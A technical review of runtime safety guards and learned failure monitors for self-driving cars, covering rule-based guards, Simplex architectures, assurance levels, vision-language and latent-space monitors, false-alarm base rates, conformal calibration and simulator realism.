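The guard represents throttle and brake as a single number, from 1 for full throttle to −1 for full braking. Four rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians, can lower its maximum. A fifth rule narrows the range of steering as speed rises, to keep the car from losing grip in bends. The guard then picks the permitted command closest to the network's output. For example, if the network outputs 0.6 and the strictest rule allows at most −0.3, the car brakes at −0.3 and the network's steering command is unchanged.

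Most of the limits come from the physics of stopping. A car that brakes at b m/s² can stop within d metres only if its speed is at most √(2·b·d) m/s. For a car that brakes at 4 m/s² and is 20 metres from a red light, the limit is 12.6 m/s, or about 46 km/h. For obstacles, the guard uses a version of the RSS formula without the allowance for acceleration during the response time. In the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s, this would reduce the required gap from 40.4 to 35 metres.

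The guard checks only for obstacles in a corridor around the network's planned path, so that it does not brake for every parked car on a bend. It takes obstacles from the network's own list of detected objects and measures their speed with radar. It also uses radar alone to find anything solid, whether or not the network recognises it.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on TransFuser v6, a leading end-to-end model, in a simulated benchmark called Fail2Drive. The benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes with rare hazards. In each pair, the hazard involves familiar objects on one route and unfamiliar objects on the other.

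| Result | Network alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly, unfamiliar objects | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Routes completed cleanly, familiar objects | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Pedestrian collisions, share of routes | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Vehicle collisions, share of routes | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Collisions with fixed surroundings, share of routes | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Penalties for driving too slowly, share of routes | 72.3% | 92.0% |

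The guard helped most in situations the network was poorly prepared for, and its interventions delayed the car. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of more familiar situations, the success rate fell from 99.0 to 94.8 percent with the guard. The collision rates of 6.3 and 3.0 percent are also based on few events, 19 and nine runs out of 300 (100 routes driven three times each). The figures for the unguarded network come from a public leaderboard rather than a side-by-side run by the same team.

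A guard at the end of the process can restrict a bad plan but cannot replace it with a better one. In one test, the network steered into the oncoming lane and the guard stopped the car there. The benchmark counted this as a timeout, but on a real road the stopped car could cause a crash. The guard also depends on perception. Radar can detect an unrecognised object, but the rules for red lights and pedestrians rely on the network's own outputs.

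### Synergistic Simplex

A monitor with its own, simpler perception avoids some of this dependence, but tends to brake for things that don't matter. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce this braking without giving up the guarantee. It builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, whose safety layer finds obstacles in lidar data with conventional geometry instead of a neural network.

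This detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle whose height is at least k·x + b, where x is the distance to the obstacle and k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.2 metres, it would be guaranteed to find an object 1 metre tall up to 40 metres away, but one 40 centimetres tall only up to 10 metres away. Engineers can use this guarantee to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the safety layer has no information about where the lanes are, so it may make an emergency stop for an obstacle beside the car's path.

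Synergistic Simplex gives the safety layer the driving system's estimate of the lanes. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest. Safety standards normally forbid this use of unverified information. Bansal and colleagues argue that it is acceptable if neither the borrowed function nor the function that the safety layer protects feeds into the other. If obstacle detection fails but lane detection works, the safety layer still catches the error. They rule out borrowing anything that feeds into obstacle detection, because a single fault could then cause errors in both the driving system and its checker.

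Bansal and colleagues calculate that Synergistic Simplex is less safe than Perception Simplex when lane and obstacle detection both fail. If each fault has a 50 percent chance of spreading to the next component, the probability of a system failure in that case is 50 percent with Perception Simplex, 62.5 percent with Synergistic Simplex and 75 percent with no safety layer. They argue that a double failure was outside the original guarantee anyway, and that a car that can't find its lane is unsafe whatever its monitor does. Still, Perception Simplex would have braked for an obstacle that Synergistic Simplex might wrongly place in the next lane. In their tests, the lane and obstacle estimates came from the same end-to-end model and the same sensors, so fog or glare could plausibly degrade both at once.

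The tests used a simulator with no other traffic, and the team made the driving system ignore an obstacle. When the obstacle stood in the car's lane, the unprotected car hit it in all ten runs. Both safety layers prevented every collision, though the car then stopped and never finished the route. When the obstacle stood near the lane but not in it, the car finished one of ten runs with Perception Simplex and seven of ten with Synergistic Simplex. The unprotected car finished all ten and took less time.

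In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer also sends feedback to the driving system. When it rejects a plan, it reports which limit the plan broke, and the driving system tries again. The fallback takes over only if the new plan fails too. In a different simulator, this feedback allowed the car to finish 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested both links in one system. Their guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or vehicles moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

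### Assured guards and unassured guards

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes in general terms a difficulty that all these designs share. The June 2025 revision distinguishes two classes of guarded system. In an assuredly guarded system, the guard uses no AI or machine learning for perception or action, and engineers can verify it by traditional methods. In an unassuredly guarded system, the guard depends on machine learning, usually to perceive its surroundings.

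A drone that has to stay within a fixed block of airspace can belong to the assured class, because a conventional navigation system can locate it and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. A self-driving car's surroundings are much harder to establish, so its guard generally has to rely on trained perception. Bloomfield and Rushby note that RSS relies on it because RSS takes its local model from the driving system.

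Designers can assure a guard that uses no learning, but its interventions are crude and perhaps unacceptable. A guard with learned perception can detect hazards earlier and respond more gently, but nobody can assure it to the same standard.

A checker that doesn't use machine learning can be crude, as Perception Simplex's needless stops show. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several designs in simulation with deliberately introduced faults, and found that RSS interventions required braking at 8 m/s², close to an emergency stop. The RSS system also left the car unable to continue driving whenever an object remained in front of it.

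Simple guards also miss hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. They also consider the more optimistic view that a small set of simple guards might be enough, because in the last second before a crash, whatever its cause, a car can do little except brake or swerve. Engineers would then have to show that the guards always choose the right response.

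From the trustworthiness perspective, the answer to the dilemma is to build more confidence in the learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this work but don't think it yet justifies claiming a strict limit on how often perception fails. Formal proofs about neural networks might eventually change that, but Bloomfield and Rushby report that robustness guarantees have so far covered only relatively simple systems. From the dependability perspective, engineers should instead arrange the components so that safety depends as little as possible on the learned ones.

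### A ladder of architectures

Bloomfield and Rushby describe eight such arrangements. In each, trained software perceives the road and plans the car's actions.

| | Protection around the driving system | Can engineers assure the whole? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No |
| 2 | An assured backup, such as simple emergency braking | Yes, if it covers enough hazards and its interventions are acceptable |
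| 3 | A rule-based guard that uses the driving system's local model | No |
| 4 | The guard from 3 and the backup from 2 | Yes, through the backup |
| 5 | A rule-based guard with its own trained perception | No |
| 6 | Diverse perception systems that build one shared local model, and a guard that uses it | Only weakly |
| 7 | The arrangement in 6 and an assured backup | Yes, through the backup |
| 8 | The arrangement in 7, with several backups for different driving conditions | Yes, through the backups |

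RSS on its own belongs at level 3. The neuro-symbolic guard is close to level 3, although its separate use of radar gives it some protection against missed objects. Perception Simplex resembles level 2, within the limits of its assumptions. Certified control is harder to place, because its monitor relies on raw sensor readings but the driving system selects them.

Giving the guard its own local model, as at level 5, may not make it safer than sharing the driving system's model, as at level 3. Engineers cannot assure either model, and two trained systems may both fail in a scene that is hard to interpret. Combining several perception systems into one model, as at level 6, has other problems. Before the fatal Uber crash in 2018, for instance, the car's sensors kept classifying the victim differently.

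Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way around the dilemma at levels 4, 7 and 8. The learned layers only have to deal with most dangerous situations early and gently, so that the crude backup rarely has to act. They don't have to guarantee safety. Similarly, in nuclear power stations, a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and an assured shutdown system takes over if both fail. A shutdown is expensive and disruptive, but the limitation system makes it rare.

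Suppose a driving system alone would trigger emergency braking once every 1,000 miles. A learned guard that resolved 95 percent of these situations in advance would reduce that to once every 20,000 miles. Engineers can test a 95 percent claim with a manageable number of trials, but nobody could test a claim of one failure in a billion hours that way. The backup still has to meet the stricter standard, but it is simple enough for traditional methods. Bev Littlewood and Rushby derived a bound that gives the mathematical basis for combining the two.

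This is a good answer to the complaint that assured guards are crude, but it is less convincing on coverage. A learned guard can make emergency braking rare, but it cannot extend the backup's guarantee to a sideways collision that the backup could not prevent. For such hazards, the car still depends on learned components. The backup's success rate in ordinary tests could also be misleading, because the learned layers have already handled the easy situations and those that reach the backup may be unusually difficult.

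The layers also have to work together. If the backup brakes readily, the driving system must avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger it. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) compares to a doer, checker and fallback, addresses false alarms by requiring sensor channels to agree. A comfort channel combines all the sensors to plan the drive. The car switches to a safe fallback path if it violates at least two safety constraints, each calculated from a different sensor channel. A single faulty sensor then can't cause a needless stop, but a hazard that only one sensor detects may not trigger the fallback either.

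At level 8, Bloomfield and Rushby try to make the backups less crude by giving each a narrower job. Radar and emergency braking might protect the car in dense traffic. On an open highway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead and slow the car sooner. The car would need an assured detector to recognise the conditions and select the right backup. Bloomfield and Rushby think this may be simple enough to do without AI. That seems plausible for telling a traffic jam from an open highway, but less so for a residential street, where the relevant conditions include whether someone might be standing behind a van.

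## How do learned monitors predict that a driving system will fail?

A learned monitor usually scores the risk of failure and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It can respond to dangers that are hard to write rules for. But its mistakes are hard to anticipate, and when real danger is rare, even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms.

There are four main families:

| Monitor | Input | Learns from | Output | Typical failure |
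|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector | Camera images or a network's internal activations | Ordinary driving | How unusual the input is | Reacts to harmless novelty, misses errors in familiar scenes |
| Supervised failure predictor | The scene and the planned action | Examples labelled safe or unsafe | Probability or class of danger | Misses failures unlike its examples |
| Consistency check | The planned path and the stated reason for it | General text, plus a few examples in its instructions | Whether the two match | Misses a dangerous plan that matches its stated reason |
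| Vision-language monitor | Images or video and written instructions | General images and text | "Normal" or "anomaly" | Raises many false alarms, or takes too long |

### Novelty detectors

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early novelty detector called SelfOracle. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary driving reconstructs ordinary scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. SelfOracle therefore treats the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels, as a sign that the driving network may also perform poorly.

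Stocco and colleagues fitted a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors from ordinary driving. They then set the threshold at an error that ordinary images should rarely exceed, such as once in 1,000 images. The method needs no examples of crashes, which is a big advantage because crashes are rare and nobody can list every kind in advance.

In 72 simulations with darkness, rain and snow that the driving networks had never encountered in training, SelfOracle predicted 77 percent of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead. Its false-alarm rate in ordinary conditions was 1 percent. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) later adapted two versions of SelfOracle to a newer simulator as baselines, with weaker results. One version flagged three of nine unsafe plans and 16 of 91 safe ones. The other flagged none of the unsafe plans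 and three safe ones. Yu and colleagues caution that their adaptation may perform differently from the original.

A density model measures novelty by learning which combinations of features are common in the training data. It gives an input a high novelty score if few training examples have similar features. The features can come from the image or from the driving network's internal activations, which are the numbers passed between its layers.

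*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a simpler check, which raises an alarm when the pattern of active neurons differs enough from every pattern recorded in training. On a traffic-sign classifier, it raised an alarm for 4.58 percent of images, and the classifier was wrong on 54.54 percent of those. Nearly half the alarms were false, even though the test images resembled the training data.

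### Why novel does not mean dangerous

A novelty detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data, could raise false alarms and miss real errors. It could flag a car's first drive past a field of sunflowers even though the drive is safe. It could also fail to flag a familiar street where the car mistakes a pedestrian beside a van for part of the van.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two tasks that researchers often confuse. One is out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs that differ from the training data, and the other is what the paper calls out-of-model-scope detection, which looks for inputs that the network gets wrong. The network's scope is the set of inputs it answers correctly, so an ideal monitor would accept those inputs and reject all others.

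The first task is also poorly defined, because there is no obvious point at which an image becomes novel. Guérin and colleagues brightened test images in steps, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent on the originals to 80.4 percent at the first step, then to 55.2 and 37.9 percent. A detector that rejected every image at the first step would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

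*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes the main criticism of SelfOracle, which is that its only connection to the driving network is their shared training set. If two driving networks learned from the same images but had different weaknesses, SelfOracle would give both the same score for the same image. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) makes a similar criticism of methods that look for changes in the data as a whole, saying that these methods also react to harmless changes.

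Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how many of the network's errors they catch. This measure is imperfect for a car because some errors don't affect safety, such as failing to detect a parked vehicle far from the planned path.

### Supervised failure predictors

A supervised failure predictor learns from examples labelled safe or unsafe. *Monitoring Safety of Autonomous Vehicles with Crash Prediction Network* (Nair, Shafaei and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early example, which checks a neural network that chooses manoeuvres. The driving system practises in simulation, where it sometimes crashes, and the monitor learns from the outcomes to predict whether the action chosen in each situation will end in a crash. On the road, a predicted crash would trigger a fallback. The paper left open how well one learned system can supervise another.

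*An Evaluation of "Crash Prediction Networks" (CPN) for Autonomous Driving Scenarios* tests a learned monitor in a simulator. The monitor learned from 18,000 camera images, a third of them labelled unsafe, and from the actions that the driving system proposed. Two measures describe its performance: recall, the share of unsafe cases that it flags, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

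The monitor had a recall of 57 percent and a precision of 77 percent when it used data from a single moment. When training penalised a missed crash twice as heavily as a false alarm, recall rose to 68 percent and precision fell slightly to 74 percent. A version that used the last ten frames, and so could pick up motion, had a recall of 74 percent and a precision of 87 percent but took about ten times as long to run.

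The ten-frame monitor had learned only from clear weather. On a separate set of rainy images it caught 45 percent of unsafe cases, compared with 75 percent on similar images without rain. A driving system is also likely to need help in rain. Another version estimated its own uncertainty by making several predictions with parts of the network randomly switched off. Its estimated uncertainty was 30 percent higher in rain, and engineers could at least use this increase as a sign that the monitor was outside its familiar conditions.

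Another limitation is that the training examples came from a driver that was still learning by trial and error. A mature driving system may crash for quite different reasons.

*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents SPARQ, which estimates whether a perception error makes the current plan dangerous. SPARQ is modelled on the Q-function from reinforcement learning, which estimates the value of taking a given action in a given situation. In SPARQ, the action is a whole planned path. The other inputs are a map, the recent movements of the car and nearby vehicles, and a report from a separate perception monitor, for example that the car's model of its surroundings is missing a vehicle at a certain position and speed.

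Chakraborty and colleagues produced the training examples automatically:

1. They took a scene from nuPlan, a collection of recorded real driving, and usually removed a vehicle from it.
2. A conventional planner planned paths through the edited scene, as if the vehicle weren't there.
3. A rule-based program scored those paths with the vehicle restored. It ranked seven rules by importance, with avoiding collisions first, staying on the road second and obeying traffic lights third.
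4. SPARQ learned to predict from the score whether each path was safe, risky or safety-critical, using only the edited scene and the report about the missing vehicle.

On unseen scenes from Las Vegas, SPARQ identified 92 percent of the safety-critical paths (its recall), and 72 percent of the paths it flagged were safety-critical (its precision). Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a method that calculates everywhere the missing vehicle could go at constant speed and rejects any path that enters this area. It had the same recall but a precision of only 35 percent. Allowing for changes in speed raised its recall to 99 percent and lowered its precision to 30 percent. The comparison somewhat favours SPARQ, because SPARQ learned from the same scoring program and model of vehicle motion that supplied the correct answers.

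SPARQ can assess about 256 paths in 0.024 seconds, so it can also suggest a safer one. In one test, the planner missed a car directly ahead. SPARQ chose a lane change to the left and rejected one to the right because another vehicle was there.

But if the separate perception monitor doesn't report the missing vehicle, SPARQ may have no sign that anything is wrong. It also inherits any mistakes in the scoring rules. Chakraborty and colleagues leave robustness to new places and driving habits for future work.

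### Comparing a plan with its stated reason

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces a planned path and a written reason for it, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light". A monitor can compare the reason with the path. Yu and colleagues tested this idea on 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from Nvidia.

They first checked the reasons by hand. Fifty of the 150 were unreliable, and 43 of these contained at least one claim that the camera images didn't support. In one example, the model's stated reason for keeping its distance was a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Reasons for keeping to the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, and reasons for changing lanes in only 16 of 42.

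For the 100 reliable reasons, a language model judge scored how well the path matched the text from 1 to 5, and the monitor raised an alarm for a score of 1 or 2. Given only the path's coordinates, the judges often mistook an ordinary bend for a manoeuvre. In one case, the driving model planned to "nudge left" around a rubbish bin, but the road curved right and the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. The car had still moved left as planned, from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

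Adding the car's position in its lane helped all four judges that Yu and colleagues tried. With the best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, the monitor found 21 of the 26 mismatches instead of 18, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching pairs instead of 15.

Most mismatched paths were safe, but they were unsafe more often than matched paths (seven of 26, compared with two of 74). With every judge, the monitor flagged all seven unsafe mismatched paths and between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe paths. On a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, it typically flagged between seven and ten.

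The monitor only checks whether the model's text and path agree, so the text doesn't need to show how the model arrived at the path. But a car that announces an unsafe overtaking manoeuvre and then carries it out would pass. The main results also leave out the unreliable reasons, which accompanied eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set of 150. A car would need some other way to recognise unreliable reasons before it could use the check.

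Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo plans ten times a second, but two of the judges typically took 3.75 and 30.5 seconds per check. A third, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, took about 0.1 seconds, but it produced the 38 false alarms.

### Vision-language models that flag strange scenes

Some hazards depend on context. For example, a car should ignore traffic lights that are being carried on the back of a lorry. A vision-language model, which can answer written questions about images, may be able to recognise such cases because it has learned from a wide variety of pictures and text. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) proposes using these models as a backup safety check during driving.

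In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that would check the scene once or twice a second and trigger the fallback if it found an anomaly. They used an Nvidia model with 7 billion parameters. They estimate that faster software and lower numerical precision cut the time per check from about 25 seconds to half a second on a powerful desktop graphics card.

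On video clips for British learner drivers, the model flagged 51 of 66 hazards, a recall of 77.3 percent. It also raised 84 false alarms on 180 normal stretches of video, so only 37.8 percent of its alarms were correct. Runwal and colleagues had aimed for at least 90 percent recall and 80 percent precision. They consider the precision target met because the model reached 82.8 percent on still images of road surfaces. But 79 percent of those images showed damage, so a monitor that flagged every image would have nearly met the target.

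The most useful finding from Runwal and colleagues is that compressing a monitor can make it nearly useless while raising its accuracy, so engineers who look only at accuracy can be misled. Storing the model's weights in one 4-bit format hardly affected its results on still images, but on video the compressed model found only seven of the 66 hazards. Its overall accuracy still rose from 59.8 to 68.7 percent, because it called almost everything normal and most of the video was normal. The researchers conclude that their system must not be a car's only safety layer.

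*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, addresses a flaw in asking only whether a scene is strange. The right verdict also depends on what the car does. A car should drive past a stop sign printed on a billboard without braking, but it should stop for a fire hose lying across the lane.

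The monitor works in two stages. Its model first receives a short piece of video that ends before the car's decisive action, and predicts what the car should do. It then compares this prediction with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor found 77.3 percent of the inappropriate actions, compared with 53.6 percent when the same model evaluated the whole video in a single step. However, it accepted only 88.0 percent of the appropriate actions, compared with 92.8 percent for the single-step method.

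In a closely related version of the test, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless objects, but only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real hazard, which is usually the more dangerous mistake. A typical check took 46.9 seconds on a data-centre processor, so for now the method is better suited to grading recordings than to supervising a moving car.

### Does looking inside the network help?

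Many learned monitors use a driving network's internal activations, also called its latent space, on the theory that they contain signs of trouble that are missing from the planned path. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested whether this access helps.

Their main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of failures that a monitor catches against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, counting ties as half. Suppose a monitor scores two failures at 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The failure has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A monitor that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5,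 and one that ranks every failure above every success has an AUROC of 1.

Advani and colleagues examined two networks, LaneSegNet and VAD. LaneSegNet draws a map of nearby lanes from camera images, and a frame counted as a failure if the lanes matched to real ones were off by more than 0.5 metres on average. VAD is an end-to-end planner. Under the main measure, it failed when its planned path differed from the human driver's by an average of more than 2 metres over three seconds.

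In one study, researchers trained a probe for each of two driving networks, LaneSegNet and VAD. A probe is a small network that predicts failure from the larger network's activations. The researchers compared each probe with a monitor that had no access to the activations. For LaneSegNet, this monitor used only the predicted lanes. For VAD, it used the planned path, the car's own motion and the navigation command, such as "turn left". A third monitor combined the activations with these other inputs.

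| Information available to the monitor | LaneSegNet AUROC | VAD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations only | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| No internal activations | 0.825 | 0.924 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.917 |

The internal probes predicted failure well, but the monitors without internal access did better. Adding activations to those monitors brought no gain that could be distinguished from zero. For LaneSegNet, AUROC changed by −0.0135 (95 percent confidence interval −0.0347 to 0.0080). Repeating the training five times gave an average change of +0.0061, and combining the two monitors' final scores gave +0.0069. The intervals for both results also included zero, though a small benefit remains possible.

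The comparison for VAD could unfairly favour the monitor without internal access, because it receives the planned path and the definition of failure depends on that path. Advani and colleagues therefore tested the monitors on failures that also depend on information hidden from this one. For paths that touched the edge of the road, the monitor without internal access scored 0.818, the internal probe 0.780 and the combination 0.802. For paths that came within a metre of another road user, the monitor without internal access and the probe were almost equal, at 0.703 and 0.705. All these scores are much lower than the earlier 0.924, and these failures are much closer to real danger.

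The audit also tested whether the novelty of a driving model's activations predicts failure. Density models of LaneSegNet's activations had AUROCs between 0.636 and 0.729. For VAD, where failures also included collisions, density models scored only 0.500 and 0.526, about the same as guessing. A probe trained on labelled failures scored 0.844 on the same task, so VAD's internal representations did contain signs of failure that novelty did not capture.

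These results weaken a common argument for monitoring a network from the inside. A high score for an internal probe shows that the activations contain information about failure, but the same information may be available outside the network. Comparing the probe with too few outside sources can hide this. In the VAD test that included collisions, the internal probe scored 0.844, which beat predictions from the car's motion and the navigation command (0.753) and from the planned path and the command (0.815). Predictions from all three outside sources together scored 0.900.

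If the result holds more widely, a monitor that needs only the planned path and the car's motion could work with a driving system whose supplier keeps its internal workings secret.

The study covers only two networks and does not test new cities or unusual weather. It uses recorded data, so the planned paths never affected what happened next. Advani and colleagues also used fairly simple probes. A network computes its outputs from its activations, so a better probe might extract something useful that these missed. The main definition of failure for VAD also includes many harmless differences from the human driver, such as going slightly faster.

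Even a high AUROC can be misleading. The navigation command alone predicted fairly well whether VAD's path would end in the wrong direction, with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance. The monitors had mostly learned to recognise turns, which doesn't help a car decide which turns are dangerous.

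### Why most alarms are false

AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose 1 decision in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 95 percent of the dangerous decisions with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. In 10 million decisions:

- 100 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 95 of them.
- 9,999,900 are safe, and the monitor raises an alarm for about 99,999 of them.

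Only 95 of the 100,094 alarms are real, or about 1 in 1,050. A car making ten decisions a second would have a false alarm every ten seconds on average. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 105,000.

Unsafe cases were far more common in the experiments than in this example. A third of the Crash Prediction Network's test images were unsafe, as were nine of the 100 paths in Yu and colleagues' main results. When Yu and colleagues used their best judge, 28 percent of the alarms were for unsafe paths. If the same monitor kept its error rates on a road where 1 path in 100,000 was unsafe, about 1 alarm in 25,000 would be real. Its false-alarm rate might be lower in ordinary traffic, because Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety, but it would have to be thousands of times lower for most alarms to be real.

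Even if only one alarm in 1,050 is real, danger is about 95 times more likely than usual when the alarm sounds. That could justify a minor response, such as easing off the throttle or saving the recording for review, but probably not an emergency stop.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration sets a monitor's threshold so that its error rate has a known limit. Suppose engineers record a monitor's highest score on each of 99 safe drives and want a false alarm on at most 5 percent of future safe drives. They sort the 99 scores and use the 95th smallest as the threshold. If the next safe drive is like the others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it falls in the top five places, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5 percent.

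With n calibration scores and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method works with any monitor and any shape of score distribution.

The method assumes that the calibration drives and the new drive are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. A threshold based on drives in dry Phoenix therefore has no guarantee in a snowy city. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which uses the method to detect failures in robots that handle objects, states this condition. Its tests include tasks absent from the calibration data. The scores of successful attempts looked similar on old and new tasks, which is encouraging but doesn't restore the guarantee.

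Frames within a single drive also violate the assumption, because each closely resembles the one before. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes how a monitor's scores can depend on earlier scores, and this dependence can grow if the monitored model keeps adapting to new data.

A monitor that produced random scores would satisfy the same limit on false alarms, so meeting the limit doesn't show that a monitor is useful. The limit also applies only to safe drives, so it doesn't determine what share of the alarms will be real.

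Engineers can instead limit missed dangers by calibrating on dangerous examples. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) did this with 50 simulated unsafe flights at a time, aiming for a warning at least a quarter of a second before the aircraft exceeded its limits. On 500 test flights, the share of missed warnings stayed below the theoretical limit. But a stricter limit requires more examples. With 50, the lowest possible limit is 1 in 51, or about 2 percent, unless the monitor raises an alarm every time. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would need 9,999 examples, and they would have to be exchangeable with the dangers the car will meet.

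### What repeated evidence can repair

A monitor can also require several alarms in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, requiring two would reduce the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The monitor would still catch about 90 of the 100 dangerous decisions, and about 1 alarm in 12 would be real. With three alarms in a row, it would catch 86, and about 90 percent of its alarms would be real.

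Errors in successive frames are rarely independent. A plastic bag that looks like an animal in one frame will probably look like one a tenth of a second later. If half of all false alarms repeated in the next frame and the monitor still caught 90 of the dangerous decisions, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms, and about 1 alarm in 550 would be real.

Yu and colleagues tested the idea on 92 of their paths, using one of the smaller judges. Requiring two consecutive alarms raised precision from 58 to 88 percent but lowered recall from 88 to 60 percent. Requiring three lowered recall to 44 percent without improving precision further.

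More elaborate methods accumulate evidence over many frames. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos converts each frame's novelty score into a p-value, the share of calibration examples that were at least as unusual. A martingale, here a running measure of evidence, grows when many p-values are small. A long series of slightly odd frames can therefore trigger an alarm, while a single odd frame has little effect. Successive frames are correlated, so the measure would keep growing even in ordinary driving. Koutsoukos therefore calculates it over a short sliding window, although the p-values within the window may still not be independent.

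*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) reports that this kind of method detected a degraded sensor and a new environment in data from an aircraft simulator, with no false alarms in the trials. Both problems persist, so the method has time to collect evidence.

Repetition works best against random errors, such as a brief flicker in a camera image. It cannot correct a mistake that the monitor makes in every frame, such as treating a billboard as a real stop sign or failing to recognise a pedestrian beside a van. It also helps little when the danger is sudden. A vision-language monitor that checks the scene once a second must wait another second to repeat an alarm, and a car at 40 km/h travels 11 metres in that time. The car in the earlier braking example needed nearly 14 metres to stop.

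## How do learned simulators and critics judge driving before release?

Before a company releases a new version of its driving system, it runs that version through simulated traffic. A learned simulator can generate the scene, a learned adversary can control other road users to make a crash more likely, and a critic can grade the result. This can test the system in a much larger number of dangerous situations than a fleet would meet on the road. But the results are only useful if the simulation resembles real traffic and the critic recognises bad driving. Both are harder to establish when the company also uses the simulator and critic to train the driving system.

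### Generating the scene

A simulator that reconstructs a recorded drive can reproduce the scene accurately, but only from viewpoints close to those the cameras recorded. If the simulated car takes a different route, the images degrade. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo announced in February 2026, generates new camera images and lidar readings instead. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge set of videos to generate interactive 3D environments, and trained it further to produce lidar data.

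Engineers can make the simulated car drive differently, to find out what would have happened if it had passed the van at 25 km/h. They can also rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, change the scene by typing a description such as snow at dawn, or ask for an entirely new scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an encounter with an elephant. Its fleet may never have recorded an elephant, so Waymo may have no real lidar readings to compare with the simulated ones.

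### How realistic is a simulator?

Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, measures realism by how the truck drives rather than by how the images look. In *Simulator realism* (2025), Raquel Urtasun, the company's founder and chief executive, describes the test:

1. Waabi records a real drive. The recording includes the state of the driving system as well as the sensor data, according to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*.
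2. Engineers recreate one moment of the drive in the simulator, with the same road users, weather, lighting and road surface.
3. The same release of the driving system continues from that moment in simulation, and the simulated traffic reacts to it.
4. Engineers compare the simulated path with the real one.

The realism score is (1 − average relative distance between the paths) × 100. Waabi reported a score of 99.7 percent in March 2025.

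Urtasun argues that this test is better than comparing overall statistics, such as how often the truck brakes hard. A simulator could match the real rate for the wrong reason. For example, in simulation the truck might brake for pedestrians it falsely detects in crowds, while on the real highway it brakes for scraps of tyre.

Some simulated paths can have large errors even when the average score is high. A score of 99.7 could mean that every simulated path was off by 0.3 percent, or that 99 in 100 matched perfectly and one was off by 30 percent. Urtasun also doesn't say what the distance is relative to. If it is the length of the drive, a 0.3 percent error over 500 metres is 1.5 metres, enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

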